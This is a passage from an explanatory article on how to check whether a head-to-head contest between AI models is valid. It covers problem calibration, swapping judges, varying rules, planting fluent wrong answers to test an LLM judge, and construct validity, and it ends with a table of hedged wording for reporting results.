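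The problems with known answers have to be about as hard as the rest. Problems built backwards from their answers work well, such as integrals made by differentiating a function. So do counting problems that a program can solve by brute force while the contestants work without code. The organiser can't directly measure the difficulty of the problems whose answers are unknown, but she can compare how often the contestants disagree on each set. If they give different answers to 60% of the problems with unknown answers and only 15% of those with known answers, the latter are probably too easy.

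### Solving a sample from scratch

Next, the evaluator should ask the problem writers to solve some of their own problems again without notes, and ask outsiders to solve them without seeing any answers. The writers' attempts help find problems that only someone with inside knowledge could solve. The outsiders' attempts can also expose wrong reference answers.

In The Token Games, three models, one of them a contestant, attempted the valid puzzles outside the duels. Their average failure rate on each model's puzzles correlated at 0.99 with the opponents' failure rate. So the opponents failed because the puzzles were hard, not because of some quirk in the pairing. Henniger and Poesia also found that models were no better at solving puzzles written by models from the same company.

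Agreement about difficulty doesn't show that the puzzles tested the intended skill. Grok 4 Fast, the contestant among the three, solved only 13 of GPT-5.4's 670 valid puzzles, many of which involved hashing. If the organiser wants to measure mathematical insight, she also needs someone to read the hard puzzles and explain why they are hard.

When no program can check the answers, the outside reviewers will usually be experts, so the evaluator can afford to have only a small sample checked. If the reviewers work through 40 problems and find 4 wrong reference answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. It helps to sample more heavily from problems where one model beat the other, because wrong reference answers there affect the result most.

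### Changing the judge, then one rule at a time

The third test is to have another judge or checker rule on the same answers. The organiser should report how many verdicts changed and whether the winner changed, because the correlation between the two rankings can be high even when the winner is different. With eight models, swapping first and second place gives a correlation of 0.976, the same as swapping seventh and eighth.

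She should also count the verdicts that the new judge could have changed, since there were very few when Marro and colleagues replaced their human adjudicators. Replacing the whole panel of judges would be a harder test.

In the fourth test she varies the rules one at a time. If she changed the time limit and the harness together and the winner changed, she wouldn't know which was responsible. She can test some rule changes by rescoring the existing results, for example with draws left out or with a smaller penalty for invalid problems. Changes to tools, time or instructions require new runs.

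Changing the rules may change the winner even when the ranking is valid. For example, allowing code should change the result of a contest in mental calculation. But if allowing backticks around an answer changes the result, the contest partly measures formatting.

### Planting answers that are fluent but wrong

In the last test, the organiser makes the decisive pairs herself. For each solved problem, she takes a correct answer and has a model outside the contest write a convincing argument for a wrong one. An expert confirms that the second answer is wrong, and the organiser matches the two in length and layout.

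In the dispute over the equation with 1,152 solutions, a judge could notice that model B had treated the two primes inconsistently. A better planted answer would apply the theorem about p + 1 points to both primes and get 18 × 74 = 1,332. That answer uses a real theorem consistently, so the judge has to know that the theorem also counts points at infinity to reject it.

If the judge picks the right answer in 80 of 100 planted pairs, the 95% margin is

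1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.08

so its true accuracy on such pairs is probably between 72% and 88%. This is clearly better than guessing, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about the contest. If A deserves to win 55% of decisive pairs, and the judge is equally accurate whichever model is right, the organiser would need about 4,050 pairs to detect A's lead with a judge at 72% and about 1,360 with one at 88%. Planting 400 pairs would halve the margin.

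The evaluator should make the wrong answer more polished in half the pairs and the right one more polished in the other half. Suppose the judge picks the right answer in 33 of 50 pairs when the wrong one is more polished, and in 47 of 50 when the right one is. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but it clearly favours polish, which will help a contestant that writes well. The evaluator should also add some pairs with two wrong answers, to see whether the judge ever reports that both are wrong. If the contest is decided by claims of error, she can plant false claims in the same way.

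A judge may pass this test and still miss the mistakes that contestants actually make. It is therefore useful to also test the judge on wrong answers that the contestants gave to problems with known solutions.

### From problems people can check to problems they can't

All of these tests require some problems with known answers, but the organiser may want to draw conclusions about problems where nobody knows the answer.

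Problems with checkable answers are an unrepresentative sample. They tend to have short answers, and companies can train models directly on problems that a program can mark. Competition problems may also use convenient numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, whose problems keep the arithmetic easy because students sit it without a calculator. A high score therefore doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

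The marking method can also change the ranking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compares the rankings of 53 models on 48 benchmarks. In the part covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, two benchmarks agreed more closely if both or neither used a language model as judge. After adjustment for this, testing the same thing didn't make the rankings any more similar. The two effects are hard to separate because existing benchmarks don't vary subject and marking independently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a lead on mathematics marked by a program will carry over to essays marked by a language model.

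An organiser can separate the effects of the marking method and the task in her own contest by having both a program and a judge mark the checkable problems. If the winner changes when the judge replaces the program, the marking method is responsible. If the winner changes only when the organiser switches to essays, the cause could be either the task or the way the judge marks essays.

The evaluator can also check whether A's lead changes with difficulty. If A wins 70% of the decisive pairs on easy known problems, 62% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, it would be unwise to expect A to lead on even harder problems. She can also keep the verdicts on unsolved problems and check them when solutions appear, as they have for 17 of the 68 Erdős problems. But the problems people solve first are probably the easier ones, so these checks won't show whether the ranking holds for the rest.

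### Naming what the contest measures

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

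They ask designers to define the ability precisely, including what the definition leaves out, and to choose tasks that represent it. Designers should also control for side skills such as following a format, and study the errors to see whether models fail because they lack the ability being tested. For example, they consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but its problems are too narrow to support a claim about "logical reasoning". *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) adds that wide use of a benchmark doesn't make it suitable for a given purpose.

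A test should agree with other tests of the same ability and agree less with tests of different abilities. The second requirement is hard to meet. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on one reasoning benchmark often matched those on knowledge benchmarks as closely as those on other reasoning benchmarks, perhaps because both kinds depend on a general ability. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked scores on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

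Henniger and Poesia use a similar comparison to argue that their contest measures reasoning more than programming. A model's success as an author correlates at 0.90 with its score on ARC-AGI-2 and at 0.57 with its score on SWE-Bench Pro. But its success as a solver correlates at 0.80 with both, so the comparison supports their argument only for the authoring half of the contest.

A narrow name for what a head-to-head contest measures is easier to defend. An organiser can sample and check whether a model "solves competition-style problems with a single numerical answer, without tools", but would need evidence from many kinds of task to claim that it "reasons better".

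### Wording for results of different strength

| What the organiser has found | What she can write |
|---|---|
| The winner changes with the judge | "The result depends on the judge, so we do not name a better model." |
| A ranking of many models agrees with other benchmarks, but only across wide gaps | "The ranking separates strong models from weak ones. It does not establish the order of the leaders." |
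| A wins again in a repeat under the same rules | "A beat B under these rules, and the result was repeatable. We have not tested whether A is more often correct." |
| A also wins with other judges and after small rule changes | "A's win did not depend on the judges or rules that we varied. The judges may share a bias." |
| A also wins on hidden problems with secure answers, and the judge passes the planted test | "A solves more problems of this kind than B where the answers can be checked. We expect the same on similar unsolved problems, but have not shown it." |
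| A's lead holds as the known problems get harder, and later solutions to open problems confirm its wins | "A is better than B at this kind of problem, including some that nobody could solve at the time of the match." |
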